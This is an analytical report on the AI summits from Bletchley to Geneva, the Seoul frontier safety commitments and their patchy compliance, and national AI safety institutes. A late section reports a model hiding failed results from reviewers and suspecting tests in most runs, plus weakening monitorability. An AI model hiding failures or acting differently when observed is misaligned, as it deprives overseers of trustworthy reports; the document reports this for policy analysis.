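China's invitation was the most contested. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) describes objections from within Sunak's own party, including a letter from his predecessor Liz Truss urging him to reconsider and work with allies instead. Sunak replied that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Sandle's *UK's Sunak says only governments can tackle AI risks* (2023) reported that he could not say beforehand whether China would send anyone.

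China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology. He told the opening session that Beijing was ready to work more closely with others on an international "governance framework", according to Reuters' *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023). China and the United States both joined the declaration. Sunak said this showed how Britain could bring together the United States, China and the EU, according to Inquirer's *At UK's AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing*.

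The next day, Britain described the participants as "like-minded" and left China off its list. China's science ministry later announced that Wu had attended the senior meeting, contradicting early news reports that China had been absent. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not* (2023) notes that he did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph. When a journalist asked why China had been excluded, Sunak did not answer directly, and a government spokesperson declined to discuss individual countries. China was not among the governments that joined the testing agreement.

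The Bletchley summit shows that a middle power can bring rivals together and get them to agree on a description of a danger, but it provides no evidence that the host can get them to inspect each other's models or accept a common limit. Britain also found it politically easier to include China in the summit than to be seen with its representatives there.

It is harder to say how much Britain contributed to the success. Its invitation worked when the United States was willing to send its vice-president and China wanted a part in making international rules. A host can offer rivals a meeting that neither has to request from the other, but it probably cannot make them want to attend.

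### Seoul, May 2024

At Bletchley, Britain arranged for South Korea and then France to host the next meetings. South Korea held its summit on 21 and 22 May 2024 with Britain as co-host, which gave some protection against a sudden change of direction. Even so, the word "Safety" disappeared from the title, which became the AI Seoul Summit. The Korean government presented safety, innovation and inclusiveness as equal priorities. South Korea had reasons to care about all three, since it makes memory chips for AI and has its own AI developers, such as Naver.

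The hosts divided the guests into groups and sought a different text from each. Leaders met by video on the first day, and the two hosts, the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Australia, Singapore and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration. They also agreed that their safety institutes and similar bodies should cooperate. On the second day, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement committing to work on thresholds for severe risks, an idea that Britain had recorded in its summary six months earlier. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign.

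Sixteen companies separately signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish, before the French summit, how they would decide when a model's risks were intolerable, and to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not keep its risks below that threshold. Not all of them published on time. The list reflected South Korea's role as host, since it included Samsung and Naver. It also included Zhipu, a Chinese developer, although the Chinese government had not signed the ministers' text.

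A summit's title is an imperfect guide to its content. The Seoul summit's title no longer mentioned safety, but the summit added more specific promises to the general warnings made at Bletchley.

### Paris, February 2025

France changed the content as well. Emmanuel Macron's government held the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 and organised it around five themes: AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety came mainly under trust. The guest list was also much longer, with more than a thousand participants from over a hundred countries. India served as co-chair.

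Macron wanted to show that France was a good place to build AI. As the summit began, he announced €109 billion in private investment pledges, much of it for data centres. France had Mistral to promote and plenty of nuclear electricity to offer, whereas Britain in 2023 had mainly offered expertise on risk. France treated its summit more as industrial policy, though it also used the meeting to launch a foundation for public-interest AI.

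About sixty countries, including China and India, signed the resulting *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. They called for wider access to AI, less market concentration, attention to AI's energy use, and safe and trustworthy systems. They acknowledged the commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul but did not take up the Seoul summit's work on thresholds for severe risks. Tallberg expects this kind of break when the chair rotates. A proposal can pass from one host's summary into the next host's ministerial statement, then disappear because the third host has other priorities.

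The United States and Britain did not sign the declaration. Britain said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little to address national security. The American objection was broader. JD Vance, the vice-president in the new Trump administration, told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

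France's text was thus acceptable to China but not to the United States, the reverse of the result at the ministers' meeting in Seoul. A host can choose a summit's subject but can still misjudge or decide to ignore what the most important participant will sign.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India, which had co-chaired France's summit in Paris, hosted the next one and named it the AI Impact Summit. It was the first in the series to be held in a developing country. India grouped the programme under three headings, people, planet and progress, and set up seven working groups. One dealt with safe and trusted AI, and the other six covered skills, social inclusion, science, energy-efficient systems, access to computing and data, and economic development.

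Prime Minister Narendra Modi had set out the reasoning in Paris a year earlier. He argued that governance means managing risks and rivalries, but also ensuring that everyone has access to AI, especially in the Global South, where computing power, skilled people, data and money are scarcest. He said that AI could improve health, education and farming for millions of people, but that to be useful to them it needed good, unbiased data and had to suit local conditions. As evidence, he cited the public digital systems that India had built at low cost for more than 1.4 billion people.

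On this view, a summit devoted to the dangers of the most advanced models starts from the concerns of countries that already have the benefits of AI. A farmer who cannot use a system in her own language, or a clinic that cannot afford one, suffers a loss today, while a catastrophe from a future model remains uncertain. India argued that rules made without the countries that lack AI would protect the interests of those that have it, though it did not deny that advanced models could be dangerous.

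That is a strong argument for a wider guest list and a broader agenda, but a weaker answer to the risks discussed at Bletchley, because giving more people access to a dangerous model does not make it safer. Better access could even reduce support for caution, since countries that gain more from AI have more reason to favour faster development.

More than eighty countries, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. They supported voluntary initiatives, such as a charter on spreading access to AI and a shared collection of tools for making it trustworthy, but accepted no binding limits. Several leading developers also promised to share aggregated information about how people use AI and to test models better in different languages and settings. In Seoul, by comparison, companies had promised to define the level of risk at which they would stop developing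 or deploying a model.

The United States still opposed international rules when it signed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led its delegation, told the summit that the country rejected global governance of AI. It could sign anyway because the text did not conflict with that position.

### From "Safety" to "Impact"

| Summit | Text | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
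| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| AI Seoul Summit, 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The hosts' differing interests explain the change in summit titles better than Donald Trump's return to office does. South Korea dropped "Safety" in May 2024, when Joe Biden was still president and his administration supported work on testing, and France had settled on "Action" before the American election that November. Britain had expertise in frontier risks and wanted to lead on them, South Korea and France had industries to promote, and India wanted to speak for countries with little access to AI.

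The change in the American position in January 2025 had more effect on what a host could achieve. Before then, a host that wanted a declaration on severe risks could expect the United States to support at least a modest one. Afterwards, it had to choose between seeking meaningful commitments and getting the American signature. The United States did not sign the Paris declaration but signed the one in New Delhi, which committed its signatories to very little. India may not have weakened its declaration to please Washington, however, since it wanted to discuss access and development anyway.

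The number of countries that sign a declaration is a poor measure of its success. The New Delhi declaration had the most signatories, but it contained no commitment on frontier models as specific as the one ministers made in Seoul, which was signed by 27 countries and the EU. Both leading AI states joined the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, but neither text required them to change how their companies build or release models.

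### Geneva, June 2027

President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi that Switzerland would host the 2027 summit and the United Arab Emirates the 2028 one, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). All the hosts named since the first summit at Bletchley (South Korea, France, India, Switzerland and the Emirates) were represented there as Britain's guests.

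The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, a conference centre in Geneva, under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that it will be held back to back with AI for Good, an annual event run by the UN's telecommunications agency. The article lists two priorities for the summit: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Safety is therefore nominally half of the official programme, but neither priority commits governments or companies to anything specific.

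Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the particle physics laboratory CERN until 2025, is responsible for carrying out the plans. The government has said that sponsors may help pay for the summit but must not gain undue influence over it. Money may still limit what she can do. Albert Rösti, the minister who presented the programme, said in September 2026 that the summit would succeed despite its rather small budget, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026).

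The most distinctive Swiss aim is procedural. Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026) reports that officials want to establish "stable and effective processes" for international discussions of AI governance. This could address the weakness exposed between Seoul and Paris, when a new host let its predecessor's work lapse. A permanent secretariat, for example, could track earlier promises and put unfinished business on the next agenda. But later hosts would also have to agree for the process to last, and the next host, the Emirates, has far more invested in building data centres than Switzerland does.

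## Do the summits serve prestige more than safety?

A country that hosts an AI summit gets most of the benefits within a few days. Leaders arrive, journalists report what the host says, and companies announce investments. Any gain in safety comes later and depends on companies and governments that the host does not control. Critics argue that these incentives produce grand declarations that bind nobody, and that hosts have little reason to check whether anyone kept their promises.

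The summits could serve prestige more than safety even if the politicians involved are sincere. A demanding text attracts fewer signatures, so even a prime minister who worries about AI may settle for an undemanding one. The New Delhi declaration, which had the most signatories in the series and required very little of them, fits this argument well.

### The critics and the hosts

Critics have attacked every summit, though for different reasons. Before Bletchley, more than 100 signatories, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, complained in an open letter to Rishi Sunak that large technology companies had too much influence over the event and that the workers and communities most affected by AI had too little. Yoshua Bengio said the voluntary commitments companies made in Seoul would need regulation to support them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary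 safety commitments*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity because it gave too little attention to the risks of rapidly improving models. After New Delhi, a Bloomberg Opinion column in Mint dismissed the declaration as "a non-binding hymn to cooperation" that dozens of countries could sign without changing anything.

The open letter and Amodei objected to what the summits discussed but called for nearly opposite changes. Bengio and the columnist raised the harder problem that a summit on the right subject may still have no effect.

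The hosts' own publicity supports the critics. Macron described the Paris summit as a great message of pride and immediately cited the €109 billion in investment pledges, according to a transcript from Vie publique, a French government information service. The French Foreign Ministry later counted 28 heads of state and government, 468 business leaders and about 60 "deliverables". On the first day of the New Delhi summit, more than 250,000 students across India pledged to use AI responsibly, and India's Press Information Bureau reported a submission to Guinness World Records. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's information technology minister, said the important thing about the investment pledges was that "the world has confidence in India's role in the new AI age" (ANI's *AI Summit has attracted $250 bn investment for infrastructure* (2026)).

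Governments advertise almost everything they do, so this publicity only shows that prestige was one of the aims.

### How smaller states gain status

Scholars of international relations call this behaviour status-seeking, which means acting to raise a state's standing among other states. *Moral authority and status in International Relations* (Wohlforth, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2017) treats status as a state's rank within a group of states, based on what the group's members collectively believe. A government cannot give itself status, because other governments have to recognise it. The paper also argues that smaller states compete mainly with similar states. Norway, the paper's main example, compares itself with Canada, the Netherlands, Switzerland and its Nordic neighbours, all fairly small, rich and democratic.

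Most earlier research on status was about great powers, and it connected status with wars and wasteful purchases such as unnecessary aircraft carriers. Smaller states can instead copy the practices of higher-ranked countries, outdo their peers on an accepted measure such as foreign aid, or persuade others to accept a new measure on which they do well. Britain seems to have used the last strategy when it held the first AI safety summit. It could not match American companies in building models, so it promoted expertise in the models' dangers as something worth recognising. India later did the same with access to AI for developing countries.

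Wohlforth and colleagues focus mostly on states that want others to see them as a "good power". Such a state earns its standing by doing something useful that larger states notice. Norway hosted the secret talks that led to the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestinians, and could then appear as a peacemaker at the White House. Canada gained recognition for UN peacekeeping, which was useful and relatively cheap. Norwegian diplomats liked their role so much that they began calling their country a "humanitarian superpower". In 2005, a new foreign minister reportedly asked them to say "humanitarian great power" instead.

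Work done for prestige can still be useful. Canadian peacekeepers could separate two armies even if their government had sent them to win praise, and a safety test that finds a dangerous flaw is useful even if the minister who paid for it wanted publicity. Prestige becomes a problem when a government can get it without achieving anything.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a host gains 10 in prestige from a summit, and that following up on the promises takes effort worth 3 on the same scale. If nobody checks, following up adds only 1 to the host's reputation, a net loss of 2, so the host will probably stop after the summit. If outside groups publish a record of who kept their promises, and a good record is worth 4, following up brings a net gain of 1. The host has the same motive in both cases, but that motive produces useful work only when the record is published.

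The theory does not settle the dispute. Wohlforth and colleagues claim only that status-seeking can support international order under some conditions, and a country seeking prestige could host either a serious summit or an empty one. The promises companies made in Seoul are a better test because they had a deadline and several groups have checked them.

### What companies promised in Seoul

Besides Naver, Samsung and Zhipu, the sixteen original signatories included most of the leading American developers, France's Mistral, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the full text of the eight numbered commitments. Companies promised to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promised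 to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples.

They also promised to describe in advance what they would do if a model reached a threshold, including, in the extreme case, not developing or deploying it. Other commitments covered staff and resources, public transparency, and the role of governments and other outsiders in assessing risk. Before the French summit opened on 10 February 2025, each company was to publish a safety framework showing how it had met these commitments.

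These promises were more specific than anything governments had accepted at Bletchley, but they left companies plenty of freedom. Each company chose its own thresholds, and its approach "may evolve" as the science develops, provided that the company publicly explains the changes. The text contains no penalties or procedure for checking compliance.

### Who published a framework?

Most signatories published something, but fewer met all the terms. Four more companies joined after the summit, bringing the total to 20. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records these additions in general terms. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from shortly after the deadline, shows frameworks from eleven of the 20, including a draft from Elon Musk's xAI. METR is an American nonprofit that tests AI models and helped to develop the idea of such frameworks.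 IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and the other seven had published nothing that METR counted.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test to the original sixteen companies. It concluded that ten had not fully kept the promise, and gave six of those an F. Anthropic received the highest grade, B-. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) summarises the same tracker as six companies complying fully, four partly and six falling short. METR's list agrees with this if companies that joined later are excluded, since ten of the original sixteen had published a framework or a draft.

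By December 2025, ten months later, METR counted twelve published frameworks, and only Nvidia's had been added. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise reports that eight of the 20 signatories had not kept the promise, including all three Chinese companies.

Sources disagree on whether Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has published a safety framework. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed one as published, but METR did not, and the institute's July 2026 index found none. The later finding is probably more reliable because it agrees with METR's.

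Mistral's absence is more awkward for the hosts. It had signed in Seoul, its home country hosted the summit that served as the deadline, and Macron was promoting the company as proof of France's strength in AI. Mistral still had no framework when the institute published its 2026 index, which ranked it last of nine companies. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight models, which other companies can download and run with their own safety controls. This is a fair objection to some of the grades, but the Seoul commitments made no exception for open models.

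### How strong are the frameworks?

A company can publish a safety framework that doesn't restrain it. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine of the twelve frameworks contained thresholds for dangerous abilities, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. Several companies had published frameworks that lacked one of the main things they had promised.

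*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed assessment, scored the same twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Many also wrote that they "may consider" a drastic step such as pausing development, which makes it almost impossible to show that they have broken a promise.

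These scores need some caution because the researchers work for SaferAI, which developed the standard they applied, and companies in a young industry would probably do badly against rules that nuclear engineers refined over decades. The study also scored what companies wrote, not what they did. But its best argument rests on a comparison among the AI companies themselves. A company that adopted the strongest practices already found across the twelve frameworks would score 54%, three times the median.

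Companies have also weakened some of their promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had diluted or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger limits. Some had made a pause conditional on their competitors' actions. No company received a grade above B- in the index's section on safety frameworks.

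The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios points out that several of the institute's seven reviewers share that concern. Their grades are opinions, but anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework. Stelling and colleagues had already found companies weakening their commitments without clearly explaining why.

It is harder to say whether the weaker pledges break the Seoul commitments. The companies promised to stop in the extreme case, and a company that will keep building a dangerous model if its rivals do has moved away from that promise. But the companies also reserved the right to revise their approaches, so one that publicly explains the change can claim to have followed the text.

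The companies' conduct is just as hard to judge. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without key safety information (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The company told TIME that it was keeping the commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's institute, had examined the model. Both sides had some basis for their claims, because the Seoul text calls for public transparency but sets no deadline for providing it after a release. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes that companies hire outsiders to check whether they follow their own frameworks. Anthropic and G42 had promised to do so.

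### Did the Seoul summit cause the frameworks?

The Seoul summit deserves no credit for the idea of these frameworks or for three of the most important ones, which came before it. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before Seoul. The British government acknowledged this in its announcement by asking companies to publish frameworks "unless they have already done so" (UK government).

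The other companies' documents are easier to credit to the summit. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI all published in early February 2025, just before the deadline or on the day. Six companies are unlikely to have done so in the same fortnight by coincidence. Some might have published eventually without the summit, since large customers and regulators were beginning to ask similar questions, but the deadline almost certainly made them publish sooner. All twelve companies on METR's December list had signed the commitments, but this is weaker evidence because companies that already intended to publish had less reason to refuse to sign.

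Since then, the law has given companies a stronger reason to adopt frameworks. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models can show compliance by signing a code of practice that requires a framework. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million for violations. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as European and American compliance deadlines approached. This supports Bengio's view that the voluntary commitments needed regulation behind them.

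The summit probably helped turn a practice of three developers into one common enough for lawmakers to build on, though they might have done so anyway. That is an achievement even if Sunak and his Korean co-hosts mainly wanted publicity, but it is much less than the companies had promised.

Governments did no better with their own Seoul promise to work on thresholds for severe risks, and the Paris statement did not take up that promise. Bletchley has the strongest record of lasting results. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits it with the announcement of British and American safety institutes and the expert panel that wrote the scientific report on advanced AI. The institutes and the report required money and staff, and they continued after Sunak lost office.

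### What investment did the hosts attract?

The French and Indian hosts announced sums far larger than any budget for AI safety. Macron announced €109 billion (about $112 billion) in pledges. In New Delhi, Vaishnaw said India had received pledges of more than $250 billion for infrastructure and about $20 billion for venture capital and advanced technology. Reuters listed some of the French pledges, and Fortune (2026) and NBM&CW's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Secures Over USD 200 Bn AI Investments* give dates and periods for several of the Indian ones.

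| Investor and country | Amount | Period | When announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookfield, France | €20 billion | Coming years | Around the Paris summit |
| United Arab Emirates, France | Up to €50 billion | Coming years | Around the Paris summit |
| Amazon, France | More than €1.2 billion | Part of a plan to 2031 | May 2024 |
| Reliance, India | $110 billion | Seven years | At the New Delhi summit |
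| Adani, India | $100 billion | By 2035 | At the New Delhi summit |
| Google, India | $15 billion | Five years | October 2025 |
| Microsoft, India | $17.5 billion | Four years | December 2025 |
| Amazon, India | $35 billion | By 2030 | December 2025 |

These figures are statements of intent, not money spent. The Emirati contribution, which Reuters said "could hit" €50 billion, would at that maximum make up almost half of Macron's total. Adding Brookfield's plan would bring the share to about 64%. Macron said that the summit had "confirmed" the investments, which leaves open how many investors had already decided.

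Some of the money had also been pledged before the summits. Amazon had made its French pledge at an investment conference nine months earlier. In India, the three large American commitments, worth $67.5 billion in all, came two to four months before the summit, and it is unclear whether Vaishnaw's total included them. The companies may have timed their announcements with the summit in mind, but repeating them there added no new money.

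The largest pledges at India's summit were new, but they came from Indian companies. NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026) reports that the conglomerates Reliance and Adani promised a combined $210 billion, about 84% of the $250 billion. Both already had large interests in Indian energy and infrastructure, so they had reasons to build data centres regardless of who hosted the summit. The Press Information Bureau reported that Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion to arrive within two years, but if Reliance and Adani spend at an even rate, they will have invested only about $50 billion by then.

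Much less money went to safety. Current AI, the public-interest foundation that France and its partners launched in Paris, started with $400 million, less than 0.4% of the investment total. Even that share overstates safety funding, because the foundation supports open data and tools and does not mainly test frontier models. India's national AI programme, which predates the country's summit, set aside about 20 crore rupees (200 million) of its roughly 10,372 crore budget, or 0.2%, for safe and trusted AI.

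These proportions can mislead, since data centres cost far more than safety research. Most of the announced money is also private, and neither Macron nor Modi could have redirected it to testing. But a thousandth of the French total, $112 million, would fund an institute with the budget of Britain's for more than a year.

The investment totals are therefore poor evidence of what either government wanted from safety policy. They do show that a host can announce a success even if its summit's safety work fails, which weakens its incentive to insist on a stronger text.

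### How to tell the two aims apart

The easiest way to check whether a government wants safer models or just publicity is to see whether it keeps paying for safety staff after its summit, when another country is hosting. Britain does well on this test, since its institute has survived a change of government and three later summits elsewhere. France and India can be judged by what they spend on testing in the years after their own events, excluding data centres and money they had already committed.

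Another sign of a host's priorities is whether it publishes reviews of earlier promises. Such reviews embarrass important guests, so a host that cares mainly about attendance will avoid them. Britain and South Korea received the Seoul commitments and were well placed to report on them. Britain's institute analysed what the companies' frameworks had in common, but Stelling and colleagues note that it did not score them. Nonprofits did most of the public checking, and their work seems to have had some influence on companies. Five of the nine companies in the 2026 index answered the Future of Life Institute's survey, and the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that companies had shown little or no interest at first. Companies would probably find a government's review harder to ignore.

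The most convincing sign that a host puts safety above prestige is its willingness to accept a text that goes against some of its own interests. It might accept tougher rules for its own companies, lose a prominent signature to keep a stronger commitment, or support another country's proposal over its own. Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement is ambiguous because it disappointed the French hosts but also aligned Britain with Washington.

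Before the Emirates host the 2028 summit, they will face a simpler test: whether they have the Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to Abu Dhabi's government, publish a safety framework. The institute signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 but still had no published framework in December 2025. Publishing one would not require any other country's agreement.

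## What does testing expertise gain a country?

Summit promises depend on what companies later choose to do. An AI safety institute lets a government check part of what they do for itself, ideally before a model's release. Britain founded the first such state body around the time of the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described the institute's mission as being to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI.

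### What each side offers

Governments know more than AI developers about some of the dangers a model could pose, even though developers know their own models best. To find out whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent or attack a power grid, testers need to know how such attacks work, and much of that knowledge is classified. A government can have people with this knowledge work alongside machine-learning engineers, whereas a company cannot easily hire them. Early access to a model gives the government time to prepare, and in return the developer learns about flaws it can fix and can tell customers that outsiders have examined the product.

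Testing is more useful before release, when a developer has more remedies, such as retraining the model, adding filters or waiting. Once the model is released, attackers can study it at the same time as defenders, and a company that has published the weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour) cannot recall the copies. Testers also learn more from a version without filters, because anyone who stole the model would have that version.

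Either side can withhold something. The government can keep its findings classified or refuse to let the developer advertise the test. The developer can refuse access, hand the model over too late for proper testing, or hide the reasoning text the model writes as it works. The developer usually has better alternatives, because it can go to American agencies or private testers such as METR, while a government that is refused access can only wait for the public version.

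### Britain's AI Security Institute

The budget comparison reported by Associated Press implies that Britain's institute receives about $80 million a year. The institute had recruited just over 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to *Fourth Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, a summary by the British trade association techUK. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) puts the number of technical experts at over a hundred. The institute also opened an office in San Francisco, close to the main developers, and released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use.

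The UK AI Security Institute's access to companies' models depends on voluntary agreements. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the government would make them mandatory, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. More than a year later, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, a Commons committee was still asking ministers, in a letter on the UK Parliament website, whether voluntary commitments were enough.

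Also in February 2025, the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and dropped bias from its work. Transformer described the new name mainly as an attempt to please the Trump administration, but argued that the narrower focus would help with catastrophic risks. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it would continue to study the loss of human control.

The tests cover several kinds of danger. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes comparing models with PhD-level experts on laboratory procedures in chemistry and biology, and simplified tests of whether a model can speed up AI research or copy itself onto other computers. Repeating such tests on successive models reveals trends. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the institute had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling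 every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months. Task length grows almost threefold in a year at the earlier rate, and more than fivefold if it doubles every five months.

The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is the clearest example of testing informing policy. The AI Security Institute found continued improvement on "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model breaks into a prepared system to find hidden text, and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. According to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), the model was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any the institute had tested before. In that letter, *AI cyber threats* (2026), dated 15 April, Kendall and Jarvis warned businesses that new models could do work that had previously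 required rare expertise.

Anthropic had already claimed that Mythos could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, as Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) notes. But a company has a commercial interest in describing its product as powerful, so British ministers benefited from having their own staff check the claim.

The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before its public release in September. In IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson cited the test as proof that companies were still cooperating, but gave no results.

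It is harder to establish whether the tests make models safer. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that the institute worked with developers to find and fix weaknesses before the models were widely used. He did not name any model that a developer had delayed releasing because of a British test. Private fixes are useful, but outsiders cannot judge how often they happen or how serious the flaws were.

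### The letter to the prime minister

The warning Andy Burnham cited to MPs on 30 November 2026 came from a letter that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director had sent him the day before. According to The Straits Times, they wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

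Some of the evidence came from the institute's own work. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports that when the institute evaluated a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, it hid failed results from reviewers and suspected in 85% of runs that it was being tested. If that figure is right, it is a problem for testing in general, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Developers also commonly use one model to monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning text. Two days after the letter's publication, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported from pre-release tests that several of the properties that make this possible were weakening.

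The letter's main subject, however, was the use of AI to build better AI, which happens inside companies. For this, the institute relied on the companies' own figures, such as Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Faisal points out that nobody had independently audited that estimate. Britain's testers can examine the models that developers give them, but they are much less able to check how those developers work.

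Still, the letter let Burnham argue from his own officials' findings instead of repeating warnings from Silicon Valley. The institute's expertise also gives Britain a role in writing rules. The Prime Minister's Office said it would publish details of proposed international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami that December.

### Smaller institutes

Other middle powers have tried to acquire the same expertise with less money. Canada set up its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year, less than a tenth of the British budget. Singapore gave the task to the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University that had started in 2022 with S$50 million. South Korea opened an institute inside a state electronics laboratory in late 2024 and planned for about 30 staff.

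Access differed just as much. In June 2026 Chatham House listed who could use Mythos. Anthropic had given access to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organisations that it did not name. The American government and the British institute also had access, and the European Union said Anthropic had offered it access. Chatham House described the rest of the world as excluded, which would include the governments of Canada, Singapore and South Korea. Japan was not on the list either, although Anthropic had signed a memorandum of cooperation with Japan's institute in October 2025.

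Expertise probably helped Britain gain its place, but Britain also started earlier and is a close intelligence ally of the United States. The EU's offer suggests another route, since the European Commission brought a large market and legal powers to its talks with Anthropic. OpenAI also decided to give the Commission access to its cyber model.

Smaller institutes can try to learn from Britain instead. Canada and Britain announced a renewed partnership on 13 October 2026. Their institutes will share information about risks and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Their first partnership, in May 2024, was already supposed to enable secondments. The governments were still "exploring" exchanges more than two years later, which suggests slow progress, though the announcement does not give the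 number of staff who had moved by then.

Norway reached a looser arrangement a month later. On 12 November Narayan and Torgeir Micaelsen, Norway's digitalisation minister, signed the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They agreed to explore six areas of cooperation. In one, Britain's institute and a Norwegian body, AI Norway, would share good practice on testing and exchange knowledge of what advanced models can do. Other areas include hosting computing facilities and military uses of AI, so the statement is as much about national capacity as safety. It creates no legal obligations and makes all cooperation subject to available resources.

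This could let Norway learn from tests it cannot run, using few of its own resources. Developers may not want Britain to pass on confidential results, which could limit what Norway learns. The statement shows that governments can cooperate on testing even when they disagree on tactics, as Norway and Britain had over the September call.

### The international network

The institutes also work together as a group. After the promise of cooperation made in Seoul, ten members held the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. They were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not a member.

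The institutes' joint tests have mostly been about how to test models. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1, a model anyone could download, for academic knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. In another, institutes compared how well two openly available models followed their safety rules in ten languages, including Malay, Kiswahili and Telugu. A 2025 exercise examined the risk that AI agents could leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

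If two institutes get different results from the same model because they phrased a question differently, a company can choose the result it prefers. Agreeing on a method prevents this and lets countries divide up the work. Singapore and Kenya, for example, can test models in languages that British or American testers would probably neglect. But the testing exercises used models that anyone could obtain, so they do not show that members will share access to the most dangerous ones.

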